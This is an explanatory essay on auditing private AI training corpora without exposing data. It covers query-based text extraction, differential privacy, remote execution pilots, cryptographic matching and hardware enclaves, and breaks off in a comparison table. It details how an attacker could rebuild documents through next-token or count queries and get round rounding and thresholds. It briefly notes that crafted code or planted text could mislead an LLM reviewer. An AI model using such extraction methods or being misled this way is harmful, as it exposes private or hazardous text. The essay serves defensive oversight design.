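Releasing an index gives away far more than releasing a filter, because anyone who has the index can rebuild the corpus from it. The University of Graz restricts access to the Infini-News articles but lets anyone download the FM-index, so the restriction seems to protect very little. At the speed that Xu and colleagues measured for their own index, rebuilding an article of typical length (about 2,000 characters) would take three seconds.

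A developer can avoid releasing the data by keeping the index on its own server and returning only numbers. But numbers can also reveal text. *API Endpoint*, the documentation for infini-gram's public interface, describes a query that takes a string and returns every token that follows it in the corpus, with a count for each.

Suppose that "Which enzyme joins" occurs three times in a private corpus with such an interface, twice followed by "DNA" and once by "the". A user who adds "the" to her query narrows the search to a single page. Each query then returns one token with a count of 1, which she adds to the next query. She gets the rest of the question, then its answer, then whatever else is on the page. At infini-gram's speed of about 20 milliseconds per count, a page of 1,000 tokens would take her about 20 seconds.

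Rebuilding the whole example corpus this way would take one user about 9,500 years. The method could still expose particular documents, and someone looking for weapons instructions may need only one.

Removing the next-token query slows text extraction but doesn't prevent it. With only counts, an attacker can try each possible next character and keep the one that gives a count above zero. If the text uses 100 different characters, a page of 5,000 characters takes at most 500,000 queries, and far fewer if she tries the most likely characters first. She can also add characters at the front, so she can start from any phrase on the page. Marone and Van Durme warn that a suffix array offered as a service could leak full documents to anyone who keeps extending queries.

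Extracts leak text faster than counts do. An exact search of ROOTS returns extracts of up to 128 words, with text from both sides of the match. If the match is in the middle, searching for the last few words of one extract gives about 60 new words, so a document of 1,000 words takes about 16 searches. Each result also includes its document's identifier, which confirms that the extracts belong together. The 128-word limit therefore gives any single document very little protection. Piktus and colleagues argue that short extracts leave "no practical way to reconstruct the full corpus". That is reasonable for the corpus as a whole, because they divide it into 2.2 billion extracts, which would take 69 years to collect at one a second.

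### Limiting what the answers reveal

The public infini-gram services have few defences of this kind, and don't need them, because the corpora are open. According to infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*, a user can request up to 10,000 characters on each side of a match, which is more than most web pages contain. Infini-gram's interface caps some requests, for example by basing its next-token counts on at most 1,000 occurrences of the string. But the caps seem intended to save computation, and infini-gram's *Python Package* drops them for people who run an index on their own machines.

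A closed developer could set a minimum count and show "fewer than 10" for anything below it. This would stop an attacker from following a passage once its count fell below 10. It wouldn't protect text that occurs in many copies, and duplicates are common in web corpora. It also fails if users can combine conditions. If phrase A occurs in 5,000 documents and "A or B" in 5,001, exactly one document contains B without A.

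Rounding counts to the nearest ten would usually hide that difference. But an attacker can add rare phrases she knows are in the corpus, one at a time, until the rounded count jumps from 5,000 to 5,010. She then removes the last phrase, which leaves the true count at 5,004, just below the boundary, and adds B instead. If the rounded count jumps again, B is in the corpus.

Limits on the number of queries can't easily separate auditors from attackers, because the auditor's contamination check takes 7,500 lookups, while the next-token method needs only 1,000 to rebuild a page. It would be more effective to make users submit their full list of queries in advance and to return all the answers together. This wouldn't hinder the auditor, whose questions don't depend on one another. But an attacker needs each answer before she can write the next query, so each list would gain her only a token or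 two.

A person can also review queries and answers before the developer releases anything, as EleutherAI did in its trial with OpenMined. A reviewer would easily notice a thousand queries, each one word longer than the last. But the reviewer has to read the auditor's questions, and one who works for the developer may be tempted to refuse a query if the answer would be embarrassing.

None of these measures limits what a determined attacker could infer by combining many answers. Differential privacy does. Suppose M is a procedure that adds randomness to its answers, and D and D′ are any two corpora that differ by one document. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

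P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

In other words, adding or removing one document can't change the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^ε. When ε is small, the answers reveal almost nothing about whether a particular document is in the corpus.

The usual way to achieve this for a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of an error of size x is proportional to e^(−|x|/b). The scale, b, is also the average size of the error. If one document can change the count by at most 1, then ε = 1/b. The developer therefore has to count documents, not occurrences as Infini-News does, because a page that repeats a string 100 times would change a count of occurrences by 100.

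With noise of scale 10, 95% of the answers to a query with a true count of 5,000 fall between 4,970 and 5,030. That is accurate enough for a survey of how many documents mention a group of chemicals. But an auditor checking whether a test question is in the data often needs to distinguish a count of 0 from a count of 1. If the page returns 7, that answer is only about 10% more likely when the question occurs once than when it doesn't occur at all. The table shows how often she would guess correctly if both counts were equally likely beforehand.

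| Noise scale | ε | 95% of answers are within | Correct guesses, 0 or 1 | Largest change in probability due to one document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 30 of the true count | 52% | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 70% | 2.7 times |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.6 | 96% | 148 times |

Better noise wouldn't solve this, because differential privacy is designed to hide whether any single document is in the corpus, which is what the auditor wants to find out. With a noise scale of 0.2, she would still misjudge about 20 of her 500 questions, and the privacy guarantee would be too weak to protect much.

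Repeating a question doesn't solve the problem either, because the values of ε add up over repeated queries. Averaging 10,000 answers to the same question, each with fresh noise of scale 10, would reduce the auditor's error to about 0.1, but a developer that wants to keep the guarantee has to set a limit on the total ε and stop answering when she reaches it. Even asking each of the 500 questions once, at an ε of 0.1, could bring the total to 50, because a single page might affect all 500 answers.

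The auditor can get a useful answer despite the noise by asking how many documents contain at least one of her 500 questions. This is a single count, so it uses an ε of only 0.1 with noise of scale 10. If 100 questions had leaked, each into a different document, the answer would probably be between 70 and 130, well above zero. She wouldn't know which questions to discard, and one question appearing in 100 documents would give the same result. If only five had leaked, she would need noise of scale about 1 to notice.

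When an auditor needs a separate answer to each question, strict limits on the queries seem better than noise. Suppose she submits 500 questions in advance and receives an exact yes or no for each. She already has the text she is asking about, so a yes tells her only that the corpus contains it too. Together, the answers convey at most 500 bits, or 63 bytes, about the length of a short sentence. An enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a processor, could enforce the limit of one bit per question. With an ordinary search page, though, the auditor still has to send her questions to the developer.

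## Running an auditor's code on data the auditor cannot read

A search page supports only the kinds of query its designers planned for. If an auditor wants to rank documents by weighted keywords, run her own classifier or score 500 test questions by her own rule, the developer has to add each function to the page. The alternative is remote execution, in which the auditor writes a program, the developer runs it on the private corpus, and the auditor receives the results. OpenMined makes a free Python library for this called PySyft.

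OpenMined's 2023 tutorial, *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, compares this with older kinds of access. At the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers in the United States, approved researchers enter a secure building without their own electronics and write an analysis on its computers. If the work passes a review, an employee runs the code and later sends them the output. Researchers can ask almost anything this way, but they have to travel, and the data owner has to host them. A programming interface such as infini-gram's takes much less effort to use but offers only a fixed set of queries. OpenMined presents PySyft as combining the freedom of the data centers with the convenience of a programming interface, though somebody still has to review every program.

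### From mock data to an answer

An audit with PySyft has six steps:

1. The developer loads the private data onto a server inside its own network. On a second server, which the auditor can reach, it puts mock data, which has the same structure as the real data but made-up contents.
2. The auditor studies the mock data to learn what the real data looks like and what her program could ask about it.
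3. She writes the program and tests it on the mock data until it runs and gives the results she expects.
4. She submits the program to the developer.
5. Someone at the developer reads it and then approves it, rejects it or asks for changes.
6. The developer runs the approved program on the private data and returns the results.

OpenMined's example code, *llm-training-data-eval* (2024), separates the two servers with an air gap, meaning no network connects them. A representative of the developer has to forward each result from the private server to the auditor's server.

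An auditor with 500 unpublished questions could use this procedure to check for contamination. Her program would cut each question into 50-character strings, look them up in the developer's index and return the percentage found for each question. If the developer's index accepted the same commands as infini-gram mini, she could test the program on a public index of an open corpus, which would be more realistic than made-up data.

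The reviewer has to check how the program computes its results, because a number that looks harmless can encode text. A program could convert a passage into digits and return it as an "average score", and 40 digits are enough for 16 characters. If the auditor and developer agree that the output will be 500 whole numbers from 0 to 100, even a malicious program could leak only about 400 characters.

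### A trial on a training dataset

EleutherAI and OpenMined ran the fullest test of this procedure on training data. They describe it in *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data*, which OpenMined published on 31 October 2024 after several months of joint work.

EleutherAI hosted the dataset, which contained just over 200,000 documents. Most were web pages from Falcon-RefinedWeb, a public collection. The rest came from OpenOrca, a public set of instructions and responses, and from a non-public dataset that the UK AI Safety Institute supplied because it contained a lot of information about the organisms in the test. Neither EleutherAI nor OpenMined names a model trained on this mixture.

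The evaluator searched for three fairly harmless organisms as stand-ins for dangerous ones. *Bacillus subtilis* is a soil bacterium that laboratories use in basic research. The other two were the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which is harmless in most adults but can cause illness in children and elderly people. The program ranked documents by TF-IDF, the keyword score that gives rare terms more weight. OpenMined reports these results, measured against the documents already known to be relevant:

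| Query | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| "RSV" | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| "influenza" | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The search flagged roughly 60 documents. EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary to the evaluator.

OpenMined suggests that "subtilis" did best because the name has few written variants. Influenza also appears as "flu" or under the names of strains such as H1N1, which could explain some of the missed documents. "RSV" is also the usual abbreviation for the Revised Standard Version of the Bible, so some of its false matches may have been religious web pages. Many of the missed documents were about products and reagents, the chemicals that laboratories buy for experiments.

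The labels may partly explain the low precision for influenza. If the known documents came mainly from the AI Safety Institute, an ordinary web page about flu vaccines would count as a false match even though it is about influenza.

The recall figures are also based on very few documents. Even if the RSV query accounted for all 60 flagged documents, a precision of 0.11 means only six or seven were relevant. With a recall of 0.60, the dataset would then have held 10 or 11 relevant documents. Finding 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true recall between about 26% and 88%, so the differences between the queries could be largely due to chance.

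OpenMined writes that the purpose was only to find out whether the data contained the organisms. A recall of 0.57 can be enough for that. If a dataset held five relevant documents and the misses were independent, the chance of missing all five would be about 1.5% (0.43^5). But with a precision of 0.11 or 0.21, most flagged documents are irrelevant, so somebody has to read them before answering yes. Only EleutherAI could do that here, and in a real audit the evaluator would have to trust the developer's reading.

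A person can read 60 documents in an afternoon. If the same share of a 15-billion-document corpus were flagged, there would be 4.5 million to read. The share would probably be lower in a corpus without specially added biology documents, but even a hundredth of it would leave 45,000.

### Testing the search with known documents

EleutherAI and OpenMined could calculate recall only because they already knew which documents were relevant. In a real audit, nobody knows this. OpenMined therefore advises evaluators to measure how well a search works before they submit it, since this is very hard to measure on data they can't see.

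An auditor can test a search by planting labelled documents in public web text. But a search that works well on one corpus may work badly on another, as Elazar and colleagues found with e-mail addresses.

Neither EleutherAI nor OpenMined proposes it, but the auditor could also measure recall on the private corpus by seeding it with documents of her own. It could work like this:

1. She gives the developer 100 documents of the kind she is looking for, in varied styles and languages.
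2. The developer adds them to the copy of the corpus that her program will search, and keeps them out of any training data.
3. The program reports how many of the 100 it found, separately from its other matches.

If the auditor's code found 80 of 100 seeded documents, its estimated recall would be 80%, with a 95% range of about 71% to 87%. If readers then confirmed 40 relevant documents among the other matches, the corpus would probably hold about 50 in total. With only ten seeded documents, finding eight would give a range of 44% to 97%, which is too wide to be much use. Seeding takes the developer little work, because it can put the documents in a small separate index and add the counts together.

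The accuracy of the estimate depends on the seeds. If the auditor writes them all in clear textbook English, her search will seem better than it is. For weapons instructions, she may have to use harmless stand-ins because she may not be allowed to hold the real text. In EleutherAI's trial, recall on the stand-ins ranged from 0.57 to 0.79, so recall on one topic may not predict recall on another.

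Seeds also can't show that the developer searched the right corpus. The developer could add the seeds to a smaller or cleaner dataset, and the program would find just as many. OpenMined acknowledges that an evaluator needs assurance that the program ran as written and on the promised data, and lists this as future work.

### The Dailymotion and LinkedIn pilot

EleutherAI was a willing partner, and most of the data in its trial was already public. A commercial company takes a greater risk when it runs an outsider's code on data about its own users. Two companies had already done so in 2023, though the code ran on records of their algorithms' recommendations, not on training data.

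The pilot grew out of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, online companies and civil society groups formed after the 2019 terrorist attack on two mosques in New Zealand. Its members wanted researchers to be able to study whether recommendation algorithms spread extremist material. According to OpenMined's entry in the British government's portfolio of AI assurance techniques, PySyft let four outside researchers send queries to LinkedIn and to Dailymotion, a French video platform, during the pilot, which ended on 11 November 2023.

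At Dailymotion, the researchers asked whether the recommendation algorithms favoured suggestive videos. The company had scored each video for signs of violence and sexual content. It put these scores on a secure server along with data on how strongly its algorithms recommended each video, and gave the researchers mock data to work with. Beers and Toner report that the researchers submitted their code with an explanation of how it would answer the question, and that Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run. The researchers found that the algorithms did not give disproportionate exposure to highly suggestive videos.

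*Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenMined staff, reports that the study compared three algorithms using 10 million recommendation records. The main algorithm, which handled 77% of traffic, recommended videos across the full range of scores. The other two recommended only videos that scored below 0.5. Wagh and colleagues think this suggests a deliberate separation to protect advertisers or comply with regulations. The records can't confirm the reason, so the researchers would have to ask Dailymotion.

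The researchers also found that 10% of the videos received 75% of the main algorithm's recommendations, while the top 10% on LinkedIn received 25%. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* uses these figures to compare how fairly the two platforms recommend content. They seem to be weak evidence about fairness, because the platforms carry very different material and their records cover different things. Each of the roughly 70 million rows in LinkedIn's data represented only the top post in a user's feed for one session, according to OpenDP, which makes the privacy software that LinkedIn required.

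The pilot's clearest advantage may have been legal. Beers and Toner write that the companies and researchers avoided an extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the data, which made the process far less onerous for both sides. OpenMined adds that this arrangement removed the researchers' legal liability. Neither gives a figure for the time or money saved. The same reasoning should apply to a training corpus, since an auditor who never holds the text can't leak it. But a developer might still worry about what the answer to a query could reveal, such as the presence of a publisher's articles.

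To protect its users, LinkedIn required differential privacy and capped the total ε. Wagh and colleagues write that Dailymotion's data governance team instead approved each query by hand, but OpenMined, in its entry in the government portfolio, describes differential privacy as covering the queries in general.

### When mock data misleads

Wagh and colleagues say that the LinkedIn researchers could not have run their queries successfully without mock data. But the mock data was smaller than the real data, and its values clustered around an average with few outliers, while the real data had many. Programs that worked on the mock data ran into unexpected problems on the real data, and the researchers had to send further requests to learn what the real data was like.

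The same thing could happen with text. Suppose "RSV" occurs in 10 of 1,000 mock documents. Its TF-IDF weight is log(1,000/10) = 2, so a document has to mention it three times to score 6. If it occurs in 200 of 200,000 real documents, its weight is 3, and two mentions are enough. An auditor who chose a cut-off of 6 on the mock data would flag more of the real corpus than she intended. A single document with a million words, or a few thousand copies of the same page, could also produce unexpected results.

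Correcting a program takes longer in remote execution than in ordinary programming because each new version needs another review. If the developer uses differential privacy, each run on the real data also uses up some of the permitted ε. But an auditor of a language model has an advantage over the LinkedIn researchers because much of the data she wants to search resembles text that anyone can download. She can test her program on a few million pages of Common Crawl, which include strange and repetitive documents, and use the developer's mock data mainly to check that the formats match.

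### What the developer still controls

The developer has to read the auditor's program before approving it, and the program usually contains her questions. The developer's reviewers would therefore see all 500 test questions, or 100 if the auditor submitted only a random sample. Beers and Toner reported in 2025 that OpenMined was developing a way for researchers to keep their code private. An enclave can also hide the questions. The title of a later OpenMined post, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, refers to an evaluation designed to keep each side's material from the other.

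The developer can also refuse a query. In the deployments that Beers and Toner describe, the owner had the right to reject any research question. The procedure in EleutherAI's trial gives the developer two chances to refuse, because it reviews the code before running it and the results before releasing them. The second seems more dangerous for an audit, because by then the developer knows the answer and can withhold it if it is embarrassing. If developers release only the favourable results, the published audits will make training data look cleaner than it is.

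An auditor could reduce this problem by agreeing with the developer in advance on the exact form of the output, for example 500 whole numbers, and having the developer promise to release the output once it has approved the code. The developer would then have no reason to inspect the result for leaked text, because it would have dealt with that risk in the code review. The auditor could also publish a list of the queries the developer refused. But unless the developer is legally required to answer, it can decline these terms too.

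Reviewing the auditors' code takes work, even for a cooperative developer. The reviewer needs to understand both the code and the data well enough to notice a program that smuggles out text, and a large company might receive requests from many auditors. OpenMined points out that the reviewer can work at any time and doesn't have to host a visitor. It has not published figures for how long the reviews took in either trial.

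Wagh and colleagues propose to automate part of the work by having a language model check each request against rules the owner writes, such as "require 100+ participants" or "block PII in output" (personally identifiable information). This would be quicker, but a malicious auditor could write code that misleads the model, and a leading developer's private corpus would be a tempting target. Automatic checks would be safer for programs with a short, fixed output than for arbitrary code.

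OpenMined, which makes the PySyft software, concluded from the Dailymotion and LinkedIn pilot that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. That is a strong claim, and OpenMined also warned in its entry in the government portfolio that PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. The software has developed since then, but OpenMined also took part in the EleutherAI trial, so neither trial can show whether an auditor and a developer could manage the process by themselves. The trials also can't show whether the process would work on a corpus of trillions of tokens.

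## Hiding the question and the corpus from each other

An auditor who submits a program for review usually shows her unpublished questions to the developer, who can then train on them. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of research papers, which found that 42% may have already leaked test data to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because the researchers tested the models through services whose terms let the company learn from what users typed. The survey counted about 4.7 million leaked items from 263 benchmarks. The auditor could keep her questions private by searching on her own computer, but the developer would then have to hand over the corpus.

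TRUCE is a system for testing a model on a private benchmark, a set of questions that its owner never publishes. Three of its five arrangements reveal a secret to someone: the model's owner receives the questions, the benchmark's owner receives the model, or a third party receives both. The other two avoid this by using cryptography or special hardware, and an auditor who wants to search a corpus can use the same two.

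Hiding the questions during the search is worthwhile only if the auditor also hides them when she tests the model. If she checks 500 questions in secret and then types them into the developer's ordinary service, the developer has them anyway.

### Private set intersection

Private set intersection lets two parties find out which items their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. For example, if the auditor and the developer each hold three strings and only "DNA ligase joins" is on both lists, they both learn that they share that string, but neither sees the other's remaining two.

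Comparing hashes of the strings would be risky because the developer could keep the auditor's hashes and check them against every document it collects in future. Private set intersection therefore gives each side a secret key. In one common version, each side raises numbers to the power of its key. If the auditor's key is 3 and the developer's is 7, raising a number to the 3rd power and then the 7th gives the same result as doing it in the opposite order. In this example, both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 101.

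| String | Held by | Hash | After the holder's key | After both keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "DNA ligase joins" | Both | 5 | 24 (auditor), 52 (developer) | 16 |
| "insulin lowers" | Auditor | 12 | 11 | 29 |
| "ribosomes make" | Auditor | 20 | 21 | 82 |
| "fold in the flour" | Developer | 31 | 92 | 79 |
| "the train to Leeds" | Developer | 40 | 83 | 26 |

1. The auditor applies her key to her three hashes and sends the results: 24, 11 and 21.
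2. The developer applies its key to those numbers and returns 16, 29 and 82 in the same order. It also sends its own list with its own key applied, in random order: 52, 92 and 83.
3. The auditor applies her key to the developer's list and gets 16, 79 and 26. Only 16 is on both lists, so her first string is in the corpus.

The auditor learns nothing about the developer's other two strings except that they exist. The developer learns only that she asked about three strings. With numbers this small, either side could try every possible key, so real systems use keys of about 77 digits.

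The size of a real corpus makes this difficult. The 73 TB example corpus has about 12 trillion word beginnings, each of which starts a 50-character string. If removing duplicates leaves 10 trillion strings, and each takes 32 bytes after the developer applies its key, the list fills 320 TB before any search begins, more than four times the size of the text. Sending it over a connection of 24 gigabits a second would take 30 hours. If one processor core can apply a key 20,000 times a second, each side would also need about 16 core-years.

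A known shortcut removes most of the auditor's work. When she gets 16 back, she can undo her own key, which turns 16 into 52, and look for 52 on the developer's list. She then makes a few thousand calculations instead of 10 trillion. The developer could also store its list in a Bloom filter, which would take about 17.5 TB at the 14 bits per string that Marone and Van Durme used. Unlike with a published filter, she would need a reply from the developer to check each string, so the developer could stop replying after the 7,500 strings that her questions require. No developer seems to have tried either version on a training corpus.

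Both versions find only exact matches. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) mention private record linkage, a related method that tolerates inconsistent formatting, but they describe such extensions as too resource-intensive for much practical use.

### Secure multi-party computation

The two sides need a more general method to run a classifier on private text or apply a scoring rule. Secure multi-party computation can in principle compute any function of both sides' data and reveal only the result.

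One way to do this is to split every number into two random-looking parts. Using remainders after division by 101 again, the auditor splits 7 into 52 and 56, which add up to 108 and leave 7. The developer splits 9 into 30 and 80. Each side keeps one part of its own number and gives the other part away. The auditor then adds 52 and 30 to get 82, and the developer adds 56 and 80 to get 136, which leaves 35. Together, 82 and 35 make 117, which leaves 16, the sum of 7 and 9. Neither side has seen the other's number. Addition is fast because each side can do it alone, but multiplication requires the two sides to exchange messages, and a language model multiplies billions of numbers for every token.

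Rajore and colleagues measured the cost of testing Llama 2, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters.

| Arrangement | Time per test item | Data sent for 5,153 items |
|---|---|---|
| Third party sees everything | 0.053 seconds | 0.026 TB |
| Enclave | 0.054 seconds | 0.026 TB |
| Multi-party computation | 12.3 seconds | 199 TB |

They call multi-party computation tractable, and it is for a test of this length, which takes about 18 hours. But running the same model over a corpus of 15 billion documents, at 12.3 seconds each, would take about 5,800 years. The system also assumes that both sides know the model's design and follow the protocol honestly, although slower versions drop the second assumption. Duddu and He cite two other systems that are even slower, taking five to eight minutes per token.

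### Searching inside an enclave

The table shows why most recent proposals use hardware enclaves. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor that encrypts its memory and blocks all other software, including the operating system, from accessing it. Rajore and colleagues found that running Llama 2 in an enclave slowed it by about 1%, though a much smaller model slowed by 18%.

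The auditor needs some way to know that she is sending her questions to a real enclave running the right program. The hardware provides it by attestation. It computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip, along with a random number that the auditor has just chosen:

attestation = Sign(Hash(program), random number)

The random number stops anyone from replaying an old attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out how such a system can protect a model and its users' data. Pattern Labs is an AI security company. Adapted to a contamination query, the procedure would go like this:

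1. **Agree on the code.** The auditor and the developer read the source code of a program that cuts questions into strings, searches for them, and returns one number per question. Each of them then compiles it and checks that both get an identical file.
2. **Verify the enclave.** The machine starts the program in an enclave, which creates its own pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs an attestation that includes the public key. Both sides check the signature, the random number, and the hash of the program against the file they compiled.
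3. **Send the secrets.** The auditor encrypts her questions so that only this enclave can read them. The developer stores the corpus encrypted, and its key server gives the decryption key only to an enclave with the right attestation.
4. **Search.** The program decrypts the questions and the corpus inside the enclave and looks for matches.
5. **Release the agreed output.** The program sends out 500 numbers and nothing else. The enclave then shuts down and erases its memory.

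Both sides have to compile the program because a compiled file can contain code that isn't in the published source. If only the developer compiled it, the auditor couldn't rule out an added instruction that copies her questions. The developer would have the same worry about its training text if only the auditor compiled it.

Unlike in ordinary remote execution, the program the developer reviews doesn't contain the auditor's questions, which arrive later as encrypted data. The developer can't tell whether the auditor is asking about exam questions or looking for something else, so the program has to limit how many questions the auditor can ask and what form the answers take.

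### What the disk reads give away

An index of 32 or 105 TB doesn't fit in an enclave's memory, which was 128 GB in Duddu and He's setup. The program therefore has to fetch pieces of the index from an ordinary disk, and the machine's owner can see which pieces it fetches, even without being able to read them.

If the owner is the developer, seeing which pieces of the index a search reads may be enough to reveal the questions. The developer has the corpus, so it can build the same index and look up what each piece contains. In the suffix array of "banana", a search for "nab" ends between "na" and "nana", so anyone watching the search would know the query began with "na". In a corpus of trillions of tokens, the nearest neighbours of an unpublished question would probably share its first few words. The auditor searches for a string starting at each word of the question, so the developer could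 piece together much of it from the overlaps.

Oblivious RAM hides the pattern of reads by moving the data around after each one, so that repeated requests for the same piece look unrelated. The overhead per read grows with the logarithm of the number of pieces. For a 105 TB index split into four-kilobyte pieces, the base-2 logarithm is about 35, so each read would turn into dozens. The enclave would also first have to rewrite the whole index in shuffled form.

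A simpler method is to read every passage in a fixed order, whatever the question. Duddu and He tested this on a database of 1,000 passages. When their system fetched only the passages most similar to a query, an observer who guessed among the fetched passages was right 63% of the time. When it read all of them, the observer was right 5% of the time. Their system has a language model take notes on every passage, which takes two to three seconds each, and they say this becomes impractical above 100,000 records.

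Matching strings is far quicker. Duddu and He cite an earlier enclave system that continuously scanned a list of 67 million entries and answered about 3,700 queries a second. For the auditor's 500 questions, the program could keep the 7,500 strings in the enclave's memory and compare them with the corpus as it reads. This needs no index and takes one 17-hour reading of the example corpus, or less if the developer spreads the corpus over many disks. The program should also send its answers at a fixed time and in a fixed length, since a longer run or a bigger file could reveal something about the matches.

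### Trusting the hardware

With an enclave, both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of each other. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several ways an enclave can fail. An attacker may infer secrets from a processor's timing and other side effects, or tamper with the machine physically. The software that keeps programs apart may have a flaw, or somebody may steal the key that signs attestations and use it to forge them. Researchers have found weaknesses in commercial enclaves, and the manufacturers have had to repair them.

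An enclave is also harder to secure in an audit than in most business uses, because the developer has a motive to break in and may host the enclave itself. It would then have physical access and as much time as it likes. Renting a machine from a cloud company would help, but some leading developers are cloud companies or have close ties with one.

Current hardware seems secure enough to protect 500 biology questions, because a developer that broke into an enclave to read them would gain a slightly better test score and risk a scandal. It may not be secure enough for a government's list of search terms for undisclosed weapons research, which a foreign intelligence service would also like to see.

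Slowdown is a minor objection to enclaves. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that they add about 5–7% to the time of ordinary model use, although the Brussels think tank Pour Demain measured 33–38% when it also recorded a model's internal activity.

### The pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a trial in which OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute ran a model test that neither side could have run alone without seeing the other's material. To their knowledge, it was the first time the enclave in NVIDIA's H100 processor had been tested in practice across two organisations.

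GPT-2 and just five rows of CAMEL-bio, the public set of biology questions, stood in for the secret material. Each organisation ran its own PySyft server, and a third copy of PySyft ran in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud. A researcher wrote the test on mock data as usual, but here both organisations reviewed and signed the code. Attestation services run by NVIDIA and Microsoft checked the enclave. The two servers then sent the enclave the encrypted model and questions, and the researcher received the result.

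The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the material, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. Trask and colleagues consider this the main finding, and they want future research to shorten the time spent reaching agreement. That seems an odd priority, because half an hour is very little compared with the legal review that outside access normally requires, and both organisations had already decided to take part. The paper also lists the time each organisation needed for internal approvals as something to assess, but it reports only the duration of the call.

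The pilot showed that two organisations can use an enclave to agree on a computation and carry it out. It didn't test whether either would trust the enclave with a real secret, because the model and the questions were already public. The outside researcher could also see the model's design, which a company would normally want to hide. Trask and colleagues leave open how to run large jobs across many enclaves, and whether the timing of messages between them would leak information. The pilot didn't involve a corpus, and GPT-2 and five questions are far less data to move into an enclave than 73 TB of text.

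### Putting a language model in the enclave

Some questions about a corpus require judgment, such as whether any document explains how to make a nerve agent rather than just mentioning one. The classifier in the earlier example flagged about 100,000 documents to find 90 hazardous ones, and somebody had to read them. A language model in an enclave could read them instead, and the auditor wouldn't have to reveal the question, nor the corpus's owner the documents. At two seconds a document, roughly what Duddu and He's models needed for a short passage, 100,000 documents would take a little over two days on one machine.

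A model allowed to answer in its own words can reveal private text. In Duddu and He's database test, specially written queries extracted protected details from the undefended models in 79% to 100% of attempts. Extra training and two model checks on each answer reduced this to between 0% and 3%. Those figures count word-for-word leaks. Duddu and He also report low rates for paraphrased leaks, but they used Qwen3-8B both to remove the leaks and to judge whether any remained, so it may have missed the same ones both times.

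Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, avoids free text altogether. Rowstron works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder. In his system, a model in an enclave inspects private files and may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A session works as follows:

1. The owner of the files sends the enclave a hash of every file, which fixes their contents for the rest of the session.
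2. The outside party sends a question. The model investigates it by listing, searching and reading files through the owner's server.
3. Both the model and the owner's server add each request and reply to a running hash and sign it. Changing any earlier message would change every hash after it.
4. The outside party receives a signed one-word answer with no explanation. The owner receives an encrypted record of the whole session, which it can produce in court.

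Each answer is one of four options and so carries at most two bits of information, which means a session of 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits. This is too little to copy out a document or a 256-bit password. But a single answer can still be damaging, for example if it confirms that the corpus contains a newspaper's paywalled articles.

Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers. It answered five questions about each, including whether the code did what the paper described and whether the code produced the paper's results. For those two questions, 37 of the 42 answers were yes. Rowstron checked the five exceptions and thinks the system was right about them. When he paired each set of code with a randomly chosen wrong paper, all 42 answers were no.

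The other three questions covered matters such as code quality, so the wrong paper shouldn't have affected them, yet 18 of their 63 answers changed. That is 29%, though Rowstron puts it at under 20%. An auditor could rely on such a system for clear factual questions, but for borderline judgments she should ask several times and check whether the answer stays the same.

The experiment didn't keep the code private as the design intends. Rowstron's computer lacked the necessary hardware, so he emulated the enclave. The model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, read the files on Google's servers. A smaller model could run inside the enclave, but he expects it to be less capable.

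The largest set of code audited in Agentic Witnessing was 25.5 megabytes, and an audit took between 20 and 85 minutes. The example corpus is almost three million times as large. A model couldn't read all of that, so it would depend on the search tool, which the owner runs outside the enclave. An owner who left a document out of the search results would be caught only if the model later asked for that document by name. The owner's record of the session also includes every question, so Agentic Witnessing would hide the corpus from the auditor but not her test questions from the owner.

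Auditor-in-a-box, an open-source prototype from 2026, gives the two sides more control over what happens in the enclave. They write and sign a plan that lists every input, step and output. A step can be code or an instruction to an open-weight model. The last step can be ordinary code that outputs a single bit, so even a misbehaving model can't reveal more than a yes or no each time the plan runs.

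It also has an appeals process. Suppose the model reports that a corpus contains weapons instructions because it misclassified a guide for emergency doctors. The developer can submit more context or propose a follow-up question that both sides accept, and the model evaluates it inside the enclave. A public log records each appeal and whether it succeeded, so anyone can see if a developer keeps rewording appeals until one works. The makers argue that they can therefore set the model to flag too much rather than too little.

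Appeals correct only wrong "yes" answers, though. The developer has no reason to contest a wrong "no", and the auditor can't contest it because she doesn't know what the model missed. She would still need to measure recall with seeded documents. The makers have run example plans in a real enclave, but neither they nor Rowstron tried their system on a pretraining corpus. In both systems, the data's owner could also plant text that misleads the model. The makers hope to deter this mainly by keeping evidence of it.

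### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the auditor learns | What the developer learns | Whom or what they must trust | Largest scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private set intersection | Which of her strings are in the corpus, and roughly how many strings it has | How many strings she asked about | The cryptography | No known trial on a training corpus |
| Multi-party computation | The agreed result | The agreed result, if they share it | The cryptography, and each other to follow the protocol | A 7-billion-parameter model and a test of 5,153 items |
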